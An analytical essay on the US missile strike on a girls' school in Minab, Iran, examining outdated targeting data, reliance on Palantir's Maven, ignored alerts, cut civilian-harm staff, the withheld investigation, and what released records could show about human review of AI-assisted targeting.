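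Thirty-six people offer little protection if they all rely on the same record. If each person independently has a one-in-ten chance of noticing that the site is a school, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.9³⁶, or about 98%. But if 34 of them work only from the database entry and two look at fresh evidence, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. Bloomberg counts at least 123 children killed, while Iranian state media report 168 children and 14 adults. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school and at least six buildings in the IRGC compound were the only places hit within five kilometres between 28 February and 2 March, so the missiles probably went where planners had aimed them.

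The officials who spoke to Bloomberg blamed outdated intelligence, rushed planning, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and over-reliance on AI. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, as the law requires, and that this went beyond negligence. The mission is not a court, and the US government rejects its findings.

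Neither account shows that AI mistook a school for a base. According to the officials, the investigation criticises people for relying too much on AI, which they could have done even if the software worked as intended. Errors of this kind also predate Maven. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after US databases failed to show its current address.

### What operators could check

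The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but the officials could not explain why. Palantir said that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. If the officials are right, these staff trusted Maven too much to check whether the data were still true. They may have had good reason to trust it to bring data together, but that did not justify trusting it to check the data.

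Three sources described a different failure to CNN, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that people ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in different software from Maven, or if only some staff saw them. Operators who wrongly expect a warning need to learn what the software can't do, but those who ignore warnings may need more time or a rule that blocks a strike until someone responds.

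An operator with a recent satellite image could have seen the football pitch and the separate entrance. The school also had its own website. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used a seven-year-old image that did not show the school. An image that old would be from about 2019, after the walls and football pitch appeared, so the dates are hard to reconcile. The officials may have used an older or poorer image than the report suggests, or failed to recognise what they saw.

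Explaining Maven's recommendation might not have helped. If the display had shown that Maven recommended the site because the database listed it as an IRGC facility, the explanation would have been faithful and easy to understand, but based on a false record. Operators would have learned more from seeing when the latest image was taken and when somebody last verified the listing.

After the strike, Palantir added a feature that reviews the intelligence again and flags reasons to reject a target. A person familiar with the feature told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but we don't know how many anomalies it misses. Staff who once expected, without good reason, that Maven would flag old data may now rely on it even more.

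### What commanders could know

The 2024 tests of Maven offered commanders limited guidance. Maven was right about 60% of the time. In adverse conditions such as bad weather, the figure fell below 30%, according to Air Force Times. Commanders may have seen newer classified results. But these tests measure how well Maven recognises objects in images, and nobody has reported that it misread an image of the school. Even a commander who knew Maven's accuracy might not have known how many records in the database were out of date.

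He could have estimated this with a sample. Suppose a fresh team checks 100 randomly chosen target files against current images and finds three serious errors. The commander should then expect about 30 serious errors among 1,000 targets, though there could plausibly be as many as 85. That would be a strong reason to delay the strikes while staff checked the other files. At half an hour per file, checking the sample would take 50 hours of work, which five people could do in a day.

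Commanders could also have known that the usual civilian-harm specialists were missing. Hegseth had cut these teams across the Pentagon by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had gone from ten to one. Nobody from the team reviewed Minab, partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. The specialists would have mapped the civilian surroundings and looked for less risky ways to attack, but it is unclear whether they would have spotted the school.

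### What the public was told

The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iranian forces for the strike, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, although weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. An unnamed official told NPR that by 12 March a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). In July an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. That month, President Trump said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

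The public learned even less about the AI. More than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth in March to ask what part AI, including Maven, had played in identifying the site, and the Pentagon refused to answer publicly. According to *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, from Iran's Mehr News Agency, one US senator said she had no reason to believe that AI was involved in targeting in the war but needed to know for a fact. This senator, at least, lacked the basic facts she would need to check such systems on the public's behalf.

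According to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official attributed the delay since then to the need to examine failures going back years. On 19 May Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). But in October sources told Bloomberg that senior Pentagon officials intended to hold the report until at least after the November midterm elections. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way.

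The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes a House bill that would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could delay that deadline by calling the investigation unfinished. The public would receive the report after the committee, if at all.

This delay is a reason to trust the government's account of the strike less, but it is not evidence about Maven's accuracy.

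### The argument over speed

Officials who defend AI-assisted targeting emphasise speed and human authority. A Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the department wants tools that speed up strikes by helping troops identify targets faster. Vice President J.D. Vance told graduates of the Air Force Academy that military personnel must keep the final say, according to Defense Daily's *Military Personnel Must Retain Targeting Decision Go Or No Go, Vance Says*. Helen Toner, who leads CSET, says that people still make the crucial decisions and that the public often underestimates how cautious the military is. Commanders have strong reasons to avoid hitting the wrong target, but at Minab their staff still overlooked the school.

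Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, was more cautious, saying at a special forces conference in Tampa that troops "have to be very careful" about how they use AI in delivering lethal force. He can imagine AI determining what to hit, but only if people are confident that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". His condition is sensible but incomplete. The missiles at Minab probably hit the place planners intended to hit, but the planners were wrong about what was there.

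The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI and human rights in Washington on 16 September, which it announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI helps to make, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

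The Minab strike supports them, since people approved it at several stages. It gives less support to the idea that speed was the main problem. The analyst's note went unused for more than six years, most of them without any rush to attack, so a slower process using the same database could have made the same mistake. Even so, rushing the final check removed the last good chance to catch the mistake. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that haste is harder to excuse when targets are planned in advance, especially when a country starts the operation by choice. The United States chose when to begin, so it could have taken longer to check.

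RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, an April 2026 commentary, argues that people have misunderstood AI's role in the strikes, and that this obscures a deeper question about how quickly armed forces are giving up deliberation for speed. It also points out that militaries have used algorithms for decades, and warns that AI tools may come to seem normal as they spread. Like the critics, RUSI worries more about how little people deliberate than about a machine acting alone.

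RUSI goes too far in calling the first day's tempo "unachievable by humans alone". War on the Rocks says the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but enough staff with enough time to prepare might have matched it without Maven. The number of targets doesn't show how much of the increase came from AI, and how much from years of planning or from having more aircraft and missiles ready.

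### What released records could settle

Maven's logs could probably settle the dispute over Claude. They might show whether a language model processed the Minab file and, if so, whether it summarised reports or changed the site's place on the list. Records from the target-development platform could show whether anyone received an alert about old intelligence, and who dismissed it. Contracts and training material could show what staff had learned about Maven's ability to find bad data, and so whether Palantir, the Pentagon or the operators themselves encouraged the false expectation.

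Outsiders could calculate how long reviewers spent on each target from duty rosters and time stamps. The Pentagon could publish these figures for groups of targets without identifying any site or method. If reviewers typically spent hours on each file and rejected many of them, officials would have good evidence that human approval was a real check. Critics would have a much stronger case if reviewers spent only seconds on most files and rejected almost none. However, reviewers may also reject few files because earlier staff have already removed the bad ones.

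No record can show for certain whether the civilian-harm team would have saved the school, but the Pentagon could test whether such specialists help catch similar errors. It could give several new teams, some with civilian-harm specialists and some without, a mix of sound files and outdated ones like Minab's. Half of each kind of team could have ten minutes per file and the other half two hours. If the teams with two hours missed the errors just as often, giving reviewers more time would help less than connecting the databases so that a note like the 2019 analyst's reaches the people who choose targets.
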